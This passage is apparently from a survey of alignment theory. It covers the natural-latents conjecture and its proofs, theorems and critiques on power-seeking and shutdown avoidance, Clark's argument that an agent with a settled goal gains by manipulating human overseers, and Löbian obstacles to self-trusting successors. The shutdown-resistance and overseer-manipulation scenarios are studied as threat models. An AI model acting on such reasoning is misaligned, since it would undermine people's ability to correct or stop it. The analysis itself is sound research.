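| 8 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 2.2 |

With wide intervals, the batches share information that the interval doesn't account for, while narrow intervals often can't be identified from a single batch. Sixteen intervals is a good compromise, with a total error of about 1.6 bits, compared with 1.0 for the exact bias.

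Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever X₁ and X₂ have a stochastic natural latent to within ε, they also have a deterministic one to within a small multiple of ε. On 21 April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. They would accept a bound of 2ε or 3ε, and reserved judgement on anything much larger. The bound had to hold for large ε as well as small. A counterexample might have earned part of the money.

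### Why approximation is the hard part

If all errors are zero, the proof takes a few lines. A value of X₁ and a value of X₂ are linked if they can occur together. Linked values must imply the same probabilities for Λ, and so must all values connected by a chain of links. These chains divide the values into blocks. Either observable alone determines the block, and X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block. The block's label is therefore a deterministic natural latent with zero error.

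This argument fails for the coin. Any two tallies can occur together, even 900 heads followed by 100, although that is extremely unlikely. All tallies therefore belong to one block, and its label is a constant, with an error of 3.9 bits. Getting a better latent requires dividing a continuum in which neighbouring tallies imply almost the same bias, and then showing that the divisions add little error.

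### The proof of August 2025

On 22 August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", and closed the bounty. In the first of the proof's two stages, they replaced Λ with a random draw from its distribution given only one observable. This resampling eliminates one redundancy error, and an earlier lemma of theirs was supposed to show that the other errors grow by at most a small factor.

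In the second stage, they improved the new latent until no error could fall without another rising. They used calculus to show that many values of such an optimal latent lead to exactly the same predictions, so merging those values raises no error. The merged latent is a function of one observable, and all its errors are at most 9ε.

Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the theorem. Thirteen days later, they announced *Natural Latents*, which used deterministic latents throughout because the theorem seemed to show that this lost no generality. The paper's translation results don't depend on the theorem, but the claim that they apply as widely as the stochastic versions depends on it.

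In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) describe how they found the flaw in the proof. They had wanted to practise on the proof and perhaps improve its bound. After about 20 hours, they concluded that the resampling lemma was false, then spent several more days making sure. Wentworth and Lorell had accepted this by mid-October 2025. With Lorell's help, Harwood and Gillen strengthened the counterexamples to show that resampling can multiply the error by any factor. Some counterexamples involved probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, so random testing would have been unlikely to find them.

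A simpler example shows what goes wrong. Suppose one smoke detector sounds with a tiny probability α, and a second sounds half the times the first does and never otherwise. Let Λ record whether the second detector sounds. Then Λ mediates perfectly between the detectors, and the second detector determines Λ completely. The first detector leaves one bit of uncertainty about Λ, but only when it sounds, so the total error is α bits.

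Resampling Λ from the first detector gives a new latent that is "no" when that detector is silent and a fair coin toss when it sounds. Sometimes the toss gives "yes" while the second detector is silent. Someone who hears only the second detector would then learn from the latent that the first is sounding, which they would have thought nearly impossible. Such a surprise carries about log₂(1/α) bits, and the new redundancy error is about (α/4) · log₂(1/α). If α is one in a trillion, this is ten times the old error, and the ratio grows without limit as α shrinks.

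The example refutes the lemma but not the conjecture, because Λ was a good deterministic latent before the resampling. While looking for a repair in October, Wentworth and Lorell thought the flaw was more than 80 per cent likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory. But Harwood and Gillen kept looking for counterexamples to the conjecture itself, found none, and expected that someone could rescue it.

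### A partial rescue with another measure of error

Each of the three stochastic errors is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under P of log₂(P/Q), where P is the actual distribution and Q is the distribution that would satisfy the condition exactly. A single event can make the divergence large if the event is much less likely under Q than under P, as in the smoke detector example.

On 31 October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the lemma for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares P and Q with their average instead of with each other. The average is always at least half of P, so the ratio of P to the average is at most 2 and its logarithm is at most one bit. The proof also relies on the triangle inequality, which the square root of this divergence obeys and KL divergence does not. If the two redundancy errors are ε₁ and ε₂ before resampling, then afterward one is zero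 and the other is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², or 9ε if both started at ε.

The result repaired only the resampling stage. The calculus in the second stage was written for KL divergence, and Lorell was unsure whether the whole theory should move to the new measure. But someone who had read only that resampling now worked might have thought the theorem had been restored.

The conjecture was still open in January 2026, when Harwood and Gillen published their evidence for it. They compared the sum of the three errors for the best deterministic latent with the sum for the best stochastic one. When X₁ and X₂ each had two possible values, the largest ratio they found was about 1.82. With three values each, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79. They nearly had a proof for two values with equal probabilities. This is decent evidence for variables with few values but weak evidence for variables with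 many, because their optimiser got stuck much more often as the number of values increased.

Another attempted proof used latents that are always available. A constant latent has a total error of I(X₁; X₂), a copy of X₁ has a total error of H(X₁ | X₂), and a copy of X₂ has a total error of H(X₂ | X₁). The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of these three. A reader pointed out that this can't work in general. Let X₁ and X₂ be random strings of 2k bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, but the constant and both copies each have an error of k bits.

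Harwood and Gillen had no good leads left but suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two, and one did so seven months later.

### The proof of August 2026

Lorell spent about a month getting AI models to write a proof in Lean, and announced the result on 11 August 2026. The theorem concerns arbitrary variables X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values. For every latent Λ, there is a function Γ of X₁ and X₂ such that

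I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

with C = 1,771. The errors are the original ones, based on KL divergence, and C is the same however many values the variables have.

A factor of 1,771 is far from what the bounty required. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so the theorem guarantees only that each deterministic error is at most 5,313ε. For the coin, it guarantees a total error below about 1,800 bits, but a constant latent already achieves 3.9 bits. The theorem is informative only if the stochastic errors add up to less than 1/1,771 of the information that X₁ and X₂ share. It does prove that no sequence of examples can make the ratio grow without limit, as it did with resampling.

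Other contributors, again relying heavily on AI models, reported Lean proofs with C = 698 and later C = 96. A Lean proof also shows that C cannot be below about 1.95, slightly more than the worst ratio Harwood and Gillen had found. Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5.

One natural strengthening of the conjecture, which would require Γ to have no more mediation error than Λ and bound only the redundancy errors, is false. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a noisy copy of it, and let Λ reveal X₁ one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. Then Λ has slightly less mediation error than a constant latent, but any function of X₁ and X₂ that also has less mediation error than the constant has at least 100 times Λ's redundancy error. A forecaster who thought of the conjecture only as "deterministic latents are about as good" could have had either version in mind.

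Nobody has written the proof in prose, and Lorell called it unfit "for even impolite human company". The case for believing it therefore rests on software and the formal statement. Lean's kernel accepts the proof. More importantly, another researcher had formalised the conjecture by hand before Lorell's announcement, and later derived that version from Lorell's files. The same researcher ran the proof through a checker designed to resist attempts to fool it. Other readers inspected the definitions and found them correct. This is much stronger checking than the 2025 proof received, though no journal has refereed the result.

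The separate formalisation guards against the danger Levine described, a correct formal proof of the wrong statement. One contributor produced such a proof when using an AI model to extend the theorem to more than two observables. The contributor read the formal definitions and was satisfied, then noticed that the proof covered a weaker kind of redundancy than intended. It required recovering the latent from all but one of the observables, rather than from each observable alone. A corrected version followed, but anyone who had already used the first proof to settle a forecast would have relied on a proof of the wrong statement.

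### How a forecast would have resolved

If a forecasting site had asked in April 2025, "Will this be proved by December 2025?", the answer would have depended on a rule that the question doesn't state.

| Date | Someone announces a proof | No known error 30 days after the announcement | No known error 90 days after the announcement | Computer-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | yes | open | open | open |
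| 21 September 2025 | yes | yes | open | open |
| Mid-October 2025, flaw found | yes | yes | open | open |
| 31 December 2025 | yes | yes | no | no |

Under the first two rules, the question would have resolved incorrectly before anyone knew of the flaw. A forecaster who gave the claim a probability of 0.2 would have received a Brier loss of 0.64 instead of 0.04. Wentworth and Lorell also closed the bounty too early, on the day they announced their proof. They said they would accept the $500 themselves, then had to add a note taking this back.

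A waiting period is a weak safeguard because it helps only if somebody reads the proof. Ninety days would have been enough here only because Harwood and Gillen chose this proof to practise on. The error in the first theorem on prover-estimator debate became known only after thirteen months. Paying a competent outsider to check the proof for a week would be more reliable, since Harwood and Gillen found the flaw in less time than that.

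A short delay is enough for a formal proof, because only the statement still needs checking. A prediction market on how low C would get by the end of September 2026 allowed two extra weeks for verification.

The 2026 proof that Lorell announced would have satisfied a judge who accepted any fixed multiple of ε, but might not have satisfied one who read the bounty's "2ε or 3ε" literally. Wentworth and Lorell could leave the constant open because they were spending their own money, but a forecasting question has to specify it in advance.

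The remaining question about C is easy to state precisely, but it probably matters more to the theory than to AI systems. A better constant would show for which realistic errors deterministic latents can replace stochastic ones. It would not show that a trained network contains natural latents, or that the network agrees with people about the probabilities of what they both observe. One of the people who extended the proof doubts that the question is particularly important to the wider research programme.

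That C = 5 is enough seems about 90 per cent likely, given how close to 2 the worst known examples are. Whether anyone will prove it soon is less certain. C fell from 1,771 to 96 quickly, but a bound close to the true value may need a different idea. It would be a mistake to treat the early pace as a trend, and 0.6 is a fair probability for the following question:

By 31 December 2027, will someone publish a Lean proof of the inequality above with C = 5 or less, for all X₁, X₂ and Λ with finitely many values? The proof may use only Lean's standard axioms. Someone who did not work on the proof must write a separate formal statement of the inequality and confirm that the proof implies it. This confirmation may come up to 90 days after the deadline. The question resolves "yes" 30 days after the confirmation, unless someone has shown by then that the formal statement differs from the inequality.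 It resolves "no" if there is no such proof, or as soon as a proof that C must exceed 5 meets the same standard.

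## Extending the power-seeking theorems from optimal to trained agents

According to the influential thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with almost any goal would find it useful to stay switched on, gather resources and keep their options open. The best-known theorems supporting it, from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), concern optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes. Training rarely produces optimal policies, and the goals aren't picked at random, so it is still unclear how much of the result carries over to trained agents.

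### What POWER measures

Turner and colleagues measure power by how well an agent could do, on average, from a given state if its goal were random. Let V*(s, γ) be the discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from state s under reward function R. Then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E averages over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front stops the value from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

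Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one final state collects the same reward forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can choose between two final states, it takes the better one, and its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three final states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4.

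The agent now has two actions. "Stop" leads to the final state z, in which it is shut down. "Continue" leads to a junction from which it can reach any of three other final states, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so the brief stay at the junction doesn't count. If the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and continuing is optimal with probability 3/4. The junction's POWER is also 3/4, but this is a coincidence, because another distribution would change the POWER but not the probability. A completely short-sighted agent, with γ = 0, would compare only the rewards at z and the junction and be equally likely to prefer either.

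### What "most reward functions" means

The theorems start from any reward function, without assuming independent rewards, and use its permutations, which are all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many permutations favour it as favour the alternative. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it includes a tie.

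For example, let the four final states have the rewards 10, 5, 3 and 1 in some order. Of the 24 possible orders, stopping is optimal in the six that give z the 10, and continuing is optimal in the other 18. The proof exchanges the rewards of z and x₁, which turns any order where stopping is optimal into one where continuing is optimal. Different orders stay different after the swap, so continuing must be optimal in at least as many orders as stopping. Exchanging z with x₂ or x₃ works just as well, which explains the ratio of three to one.

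The swap depends on a symmetry of the environment. The options after an action *a* contain a copy of the options after *b* if exchanging some pairs of states turns every pattern of visits available after *b* into one available after *a*. If, in addition, the agent can reach the states involved only by taking *a* or *b*, then *a* is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments meet this condition exactly. The condition is much easier to meet for agents that maximise average reward, because only the patterns that can continue forever have to match.

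The second version covers shutdown. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leaves the player on a "game over" screen for good, while a player who moves away can still reach thousands of other states and stay in them. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions on the game's states, although hardly any of those functions resemble the real score.

### More power but less often optimal

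Optimal agents do not always tend to go where they have more POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix, and Turner's thesis repeats it. In the counterexample, an agent can go north, to a state with POWER 3/4, or north-east, to one with POWER 2/3, but going north is optimal with probability only 1/3.

The following layout gives these numbers. The agent can go north to a room, where it can stay forever or walk on into a hall, or it can go north-east directly to the hall. The hall has two doors, each leading to a different final state. From the room, the agent can still reach three permanent places (the room and the two final states), but from the hall it can reach only two. If the rewards are independent and uniform, the best of the three places is behind one of the doors with probability 2/3. When it is, the room is a detour, and an agent with γ close to 1 does slightly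 better by going straight to the hall.

The example disproves the general claim that an action leading to more POWER is optimal at least as often as the alternative. The weaker claim about "most" reward distributions fails too, because permuting independent, identically distributed rewards leaves their distribution unchanged. POWER is an average, so one more option raises it even if the agent seldom needs that option, whereas the theorems concern how often an action is optimal. The example also shows that the theorems are not true by definition. A correct summary of them has to mention a fork, where two actions lead to separate parts of the environment and one part contains a copy of the other.

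### Decision-makers that are not optimal

An optimal policy always buys the winning lottery ticket, so POWER defined by optimal policies can count outcomes that a learner would never reach. In a more extreme example from Turner and colleagues, turning left gives an agent an easy choice between two final states. Turning right offers three, but two of them can each be reached only by one specific action out of 10^(10^10). An optimal agent has more POWER on the right, but a learner that has to try actions out will never find those two actions, so for practical purposes it has more power on the left. Turner and colleagues therefore also define POWER relative to the best policy an agent knows.

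The first real extension is Turner's work with Prasad Tadepalli on retargetability, a chapter of Turner (2022), *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as the reward used in training, can redirect it from one outcome to each of several others. Suppose an agent picks each of the four final states with a probability proportional to e^(reward). It often fails to pick the best one, but averaged over the 24 ways of assigning the rewards to the states, it still ends up in z only a quarter of the time. The theorem covers a wide range of retargetable procedures, and the tendency to end up in the larger set of outcomes gets stronger as that set grows. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always takes the action listed first, because that procedure is not retargetable.

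Turner believes that useful training processes are often retargetable, but whether a particular process is retargetable enough still has to be shown. For instance, if a learner never encounters an outcome during training, raising the reward for that outcome has no effect.

The theorem also counts parameter settings rather than agents. In a forum exchange, Jannes Elstner pointed out that the parameter belongs to the training procedure. If we trained one system for every permutation of the rewards, most of those systems would seek power, but this doesn't show that the one system somebody actually trains is likely to.

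### Goals that fit the training data

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to make the results apply more closely to individual agents. They assume that a trained agent has learned a goal from the training-compatible set, the set of goals consistent with the rewards it received. Those rewards don't constrain the goal in states the agent has never visited, so many goals are compatible with training, and the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, notes that this replaces one idealisation, that the agent is optimal for a random reward function, with another, that it has a goal and the goal fits the training data.

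Whether a trained agent avoids shutdown can depend heavily on what training has fixed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has learned to value shutdown at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that its goal gives each unfamiliar final state an independent value drawn uniformly from that scale. If it can reach three such states, the chance that at least one beats shutdown is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. With 30, it is 96 per cent. The agent would therefore probably choose shutdown in a small environment, but the counting argument would still hold in a large one. This assumes that the agent values unfamiliar states independently. An agent that had learned to dislike everything unfamiliar would choose shutdown however many alternatives it had.

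Nobody has derived the right distribution from an account of how training works. Turner and colleagues admit that some permutations may be much more likely than others, since developers try to specify good rewards, but add that it may still be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

### Partial observation, histories and other agents

Turner and colleagues assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, note that an ordinary MDP can nearly reproduce the dynamics of one in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The usual method treats the agent's beliefs as the states, but this doesn't extend the counting argument to this case, because the rewards of beliefs can't be permuted freely. A belief split evenly between two states, for example,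 must have the average of their rewards.

It is better to keep permuting the rewards of the underlying states. The swap uses only the visit frequencies the agent can achieve after each action, so it still works for comparing two actions if one action's set of frequencies contains a copy of the other's. That condition is harder to meet, though. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are behind three unmarked doors, the agent can't pick the best, so continuing gives it a single gamble instead of three options. With uniformly distributed rewards, the probability that it prefers to continue falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

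An agent may also care about whole histories instead of adding up rewards for separate states. The result then depends on which histories count as different. Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no choices, and the first decides whether it is shut down. If a history ends at shutdown, there is one history with shutdown and 2⁹ = 512 without it. With independent, identically distributed utilities, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 512/513. If a history also records nine yes-or-no signals that the agent sends after shutdown to a machine that no longer responds, there are 512 histories with shutdown and 512 without it, so the probability is 1/2.

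No theorem covers environments with several agents, but Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They don't define resources or detriment, and they say that it is not formally understood when agents that seek POWER disempower others. An agent can have power without reducing anyone else's. In an example by Christian Tarsney, friends ordering a pizza are all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza and nobody has lost any.

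### When a safe agent stays safe

The theorems so far describe what agents tend to do across many possible goals. Gunter and colleagues start from one agent that is known to shut down and ask whether it still shuts down in a slightly different environment. They model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave, and prove two results.

The first result covers nearly optimal policies. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches one in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead". Similarity depends on how states behave, so the two environments needn't have the same number of states. A policy plays dead if it goes to a state that closely resembles a safe one but has a way out, as when a machine goes quiet but can wake itself up.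 Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment and still stop an agent that always shuts down from ever doing so.

The second result covers fixed policies such as language models and doesn't require knowing a reward function. The states are numerical representations of the model's input, and a small change in the input changes the output probabilities only a little. Gunter and colleagues bound how fast the probability of shutting down can fall, depending on how quickly the original agent shuts down. For example, suppose an agent shuts down with probability 0.1 at each step, and a change in the environment adds a 0.001 chance per step that it gets caught in an endless loop. It still shuts down 99 per cent of the time. If its original probability of shutting down were only 0.001 per step, it would do so 50 per cent of the time.

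These results apply only after somebody has shown that an agent is safe, so they don't conflict with the theorems about most reward functions. The first result also requires knowing the reward function the agent pursues, so it doesn't help with an agent that has learned an unintended goal. The definition of safety allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, as long as it eventually shuts down.

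### Power as a set of available lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent that maximises expected utility, without using discounted rewards. The agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes, which can be whole histories. Its power at any point is the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can still bring about. Its utility function is drawn at random from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no utility function in advance and assigns probability zero to complete indifference.

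One can compare two sets of lotteries in several ways, and Tarsney proves a result for each.

| A gives more power than B if the lotteries available at A … | A random agent that can go to A or B goes to A … |
|---|---|
| include all those at B, and more | with probability above 1/2 |
| contain all those at B in their interior | with probability 1 |
| include a relabelled copy of those at B, and more | with probability at least 1/2 |
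| contain a relabelled copy of those at B in their interior | with probability above 1/2 |

"In their interior" means that A extends the possibilities at B in every direction. (Tarsney's example of why the last row does not guarantee a probability of 1 fails to meet this definition, since it uses a line segment, which has no interior among lotteries over four outcomes. Another example is easy to find.) With some idealisation, survival is a case of the first row, because a dead agent is left with one lottery and a living one can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing.

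Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the first two relations rarely apply. The relabelled versions cover more cases, including the choice between stopping and continuing, but they still leave many pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney proves that this gap can't be filled, because any complete ranking of situations by power will fail to predict some choices. Suppose there are four outcomes. At A, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. At B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and gets each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers A, where it is certain to get an outcome it likes, instead of having a 5/6 chance at B. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers B, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing which kind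 of agent is more common, we can't say which choice is more likely.

An important exception is near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with near-certainty would be in almost the best possible position for any goal. Most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted by such power, unless gaining it required a large sacrifice or they could already expect to do very well without it. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts a lot if one AI system has a good chance of near-absolute power, but perhaps rather little if many agents keep each other in check.

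### The critics

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires are random. Using decision theory, he finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving one's desires and towards keeping choices open, but not towards survival. According to Clark, Gallow thinks we should not give better than even odds that such an agent will promote its own survival. This differs from Tarsney's result because Tarsney assumes that a living agent can reproduce whatever would happen after its death. If people treat an idle machine differently from a dead one, the agent can't do this. There are then some lotteries it can get only by surviving and others it can get only by dying, so neither set contains the other.

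Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. Even if power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that prefers to keep its options open may even have reason to leave humans in charge of their own affairs because, as Gallow points out, disempowering them would leave it with fewer agents to interact with.

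Another of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three other final states, the counting argument gives a probability of 97/100 that an agent ends up in Dreamland. We could then make most agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, unless a sensible agent would see the 97 states as hardly different from being switched off. It surely would, but this undermines the original argument. If an agent may treat 97 states as one, it may also treat x₁, x₂ and x₃ as one, and the original probability of 3/4 depended on how we drew the diagram.

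A defender of the theorems can reply that most goals are about the outside world, which Dreamland and shutdown affect in the same way, while the other states may affect it differently. I think this reply works for some environments, but the defender can no longer claim to know nothing about the agent's goals, because they have to specify which features of the world the agent cares about and then count goals defined over those features.

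Thorstad's most serious objection is that we can't learn what an agent will do from permutations of its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those two values swapped would rob her, but Thorstad could not easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that favour crime without making him more dangerous. Similarly, a system trained on good but imperfect data may prefer shutdown to harming people for reasons that don't depend on the number of harmful options.

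Tarsney, responding to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's arguments, concedes much of this. He doesn't claim that real systems have nearly random goals, and he thinks the theorems describe a default that matters only if it is hard to train out. But the exact odds may not matter much, because even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming. Thorstad's own evidence is weak in one respect. He shows that a language model gives sensible answers when asked whether it would infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research, which is evidence that the model understands the problem. But as Turner stresses in his thesis, a capable system might know exactly what people want and still pursue something else.

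### A preprint about human veto power

Clark's August 2026 preprint considers a single agent with a settled goal instead of random goals. "Settled" means that the agent sees no chance that an override would correct either the goal or its own mistakes. All else equal, such an agent does better when people are less likely to override it, because an override may stop it from reaching its goal. This is true, but it follows almost directly from the assumptions. The argument doesn't extend Turner's theorems, since it includes no claim about how many trained agents are like this.

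An agent that values human welfare has no reason to kill its overseers, but it may have a reason to manipulate them. Suppose 100 overseers can veto a system that looks after eight billion people. If the agent simply adds up welfare, harm to the overseers is at most about one 80-millionth of the total. Under Clark's conditions, that harm deters the agent only if controlling the overseers would gain it no more than that share of its goal.

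This is a useful warning against expecting a good goal to protect human control automatically. But the comparison sets the most the agent could achieve equal to the population's total welfare, which Clark admits is a stipulation. It also assumes that manipulating 100 overseers harms nobody else. And if the agent expects its overseers to catch some of its errors, it has a reason to keep the overseers that doesn't shrink with their share of the population. Clark states that nobody has established how common settled goals are, so the preprint makes no progress on the question about trained agents.

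### Turner's change of mind

Turner has drawn very different conclusions from his theorems over time. The 2021 paper cautions that they don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. In his May 2022 thesis, he went much further, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system a reason to take over the world. He put the probability that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent. By early 2023, he was writing online that he sometimes imagined retracting the 2021 paper, because it might mislead people into thinking that optimal policies are a good guide to what reinforcement learning produces. He still accepted the proofs, but he had come to believe that reward shapes a network during training without necessarily becoming its goal. He preferred the later work on retargetability because it doesn't require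 agents to be optimal.

### A conjecture with one undefined term

The obvious generalisation can be written almost exactly. Take a particular training procedure and the four final states from the first example, none of which the agent visits in training. Let R be the reward function that the trained agent has learned. Then, over the random choices made in training,

P(max(R(x₁), R(x₂), R(x₃)) > R(z)) > 1/2

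Everything here has an agreed definition except R. For a simple program that stores an estimated reward for each state in a table, R is the table, and the probability depends on the table's initial values. If these were independent random numbers, the four unvisited states still have them, and the probability is 3/4. If they were all zero, the four states are tied, and the probability is 0.

Most neural networks contain no such table. Their behaviour doesn't determine R either, because every policy is optimal for a reward function that gives all states the same reward. If we only accept an R that explains the choice between stopping and continuing, the conjecture just restates what the agent did. The formal measures of goal-directedness that Clark cites need a candidate goal to start with. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* identifies a similar gap in the informal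 argument, which requires an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. According to that paper, the existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of the instrumental convergence thesis.

Until somebody defines R, a credence in the conjecture has no clear meaning. A forecaster can still predict a theorem about behaviour. Such a theorem may be within reach for a toy network, because training on many small choices could teach it that the side with more options more often contains the best one. The wording has to exclude the table, for which the proof takes two lines. Analysing how a trained network behaves in unfamiliar situations is hard, and few people seem to be working on this version, so I would put the probability at about 0.2 for the following question:

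By 31 December 2029, will someone publish a proof that a neural network trained by reinforcement learning avoids shutdown with probability at least 0.6 in the following test? The network receives a description of its environment and chooses between an action that leads to a shutdown state and one that leaves at least three other final states open. None of these final states occurs in training, and a fair coin decides which action leads to shutdown. The network must have at least one hidden layer, start training from random weights, and contain no built-in planner or table of rewards. The training rewards must not all be equal, and the result must hold for at least half of their permutations over the final states used in training. The proof must name the training algorithm and may not assume that the network maximises any reward function in the test. The question resolves "yes" if the proof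 appears in a refereed venue, or if a proof checker accepts it and two researchers who did not work on it confirm that the formal statement meets these conditions. Otherwise, it resolves "no" at the deadline.

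## Whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does

An agent with a long-term goal can build a more capable successor or rewrite its own program, so a safety guarantee for the first agent is of little use unless it also covers the later ones. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked which designs "tile", meaning that an agent approves of successors that follow the same design. They studied agents that act only on proof and found that Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle to tiling. Researchers have since found several ways around it, all with drawbacks.

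### An agent that acts only on proof

Let S be a theory that includes Peano arithmetic, and write □φ for "S proves φ". The agent M takes an action only after finding a proof in S that the action is safe. It is considering building M′, a faster machine that follows the same rule with the same theory. Before building it, M has to prove that whatever M′ does will be safe.

1. M′ will take some action b that M can't predict.
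2. M knows the rule that M′ follows, so it can prove that if M′ takes b, then □(b is safe).
3. To conclude that b is safe, M needs the statement "if □(b is safe), then b is safe".
4. Since M doesn't know which action b will be, it needs this statement for every possible b.

So S has to prove that its own theorems about safety are true. By Löb's theorem, a theory like S proves "if □φ, then φ" only if it also proves φ. M can therefore complete step 3 only for actions it has already proved safe. M might be able to check every action in advance if M′ had only ten to choose from, but M′ was built to find actions that M couldn't find. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean Principle", which requires a tiling result to work even if the first agent can't predict what the second will do.

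*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) shows the same obstacle in a toy example. A program that accepts provably safe successors fails to prove that it is safe itself, and it can trust itself again only if the set-up is changed.

### A short proof of Löb's theorem

The proof uses three facts about provability.

- (a) If S proves φ, then S proves □φ, because S can check the proof.
- (b) S proves that if □(φ → χ) and □φ, then □χ.
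- (c) S proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

It also needs a sentence ψ that refers to itself and says "if S proves this sentence, then φ". Gödel showed how to write such sentences in arithmetic. Now suppose S proves "if □φ, then φ". S can then reason as follows:

1. ψ is equivalent to "if □ψ, then φ".
2. If □ψ, then □(□ψ → φ), by step 1 with (a) and (b).
3. If □ψ, then □□ψ, by (c).
4. If □ψ, then □φ, by steps 2 and 3 with (b).
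5. If □ψ, then φ, by step 4 and the supposition.
6. Step 5 is what ψ says, so ψ is true.
7. S has now proved ψ, so by (a) it also proves □ψ.
8. Steps 5 and 7 give φ.

If φ is the sentence 0 = 1, Löb's theorem implies that a consistent theory can't prove "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1". That statement is equivalent to the theory's own consistency, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's.

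The proof also answers the simplest version of Levine's question about proof lengths. Step 7 requires checking a proof of ψ line by line within S, which takes a number of symbols polynomial in that proof's length. The other steps add less. With a standard coding of formulas, the length of the proof of φ is therefore at most polynomial in the length of the proof of "if □φ, then φ". A forecasting question would have to be about the exact rate of growth.

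### Successors that trust less and less

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let S₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Sₖ₊₁ be Sₖ together with the axioms that whatever Sₖ proves is true. An agent that uses S₁₀ can approve a successor that uses S₉, which can approve one that uses S₈. After ten handovers, the agent uses plain Peano arithmetic and cannot approve another successor this way.

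An agent whose theory trusts every Sₖ can pick k = 1,000,000 for its successor, but k falls with each successor after that, so starting higher only postpones the end. Each successor trusts less mathematics than its predecessor, even if it is faster and better informed.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe endless sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. One such sequence uses the set theory ZFC. Let Tₙ be Peano arithmetic plus axioms stating that if no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. If ZFC is consistent, an agent that reasons in Tₙ can check the numbers up to n, find no such proof, and conclude that it can trust a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁.

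Perhaps surprisingly, these theories are consistent. If ZFC contained a contradiction, the chain would stop at some number k, and every theory from Tₖ on would in effect be Peano arithmetic. Working backwards from there, one could show that all the earlier theories were sound as well. So if some Tₙ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that, and would thereby prove its own consistency. A consistent ZFC can't do this, so every Tₙ must be consistent.

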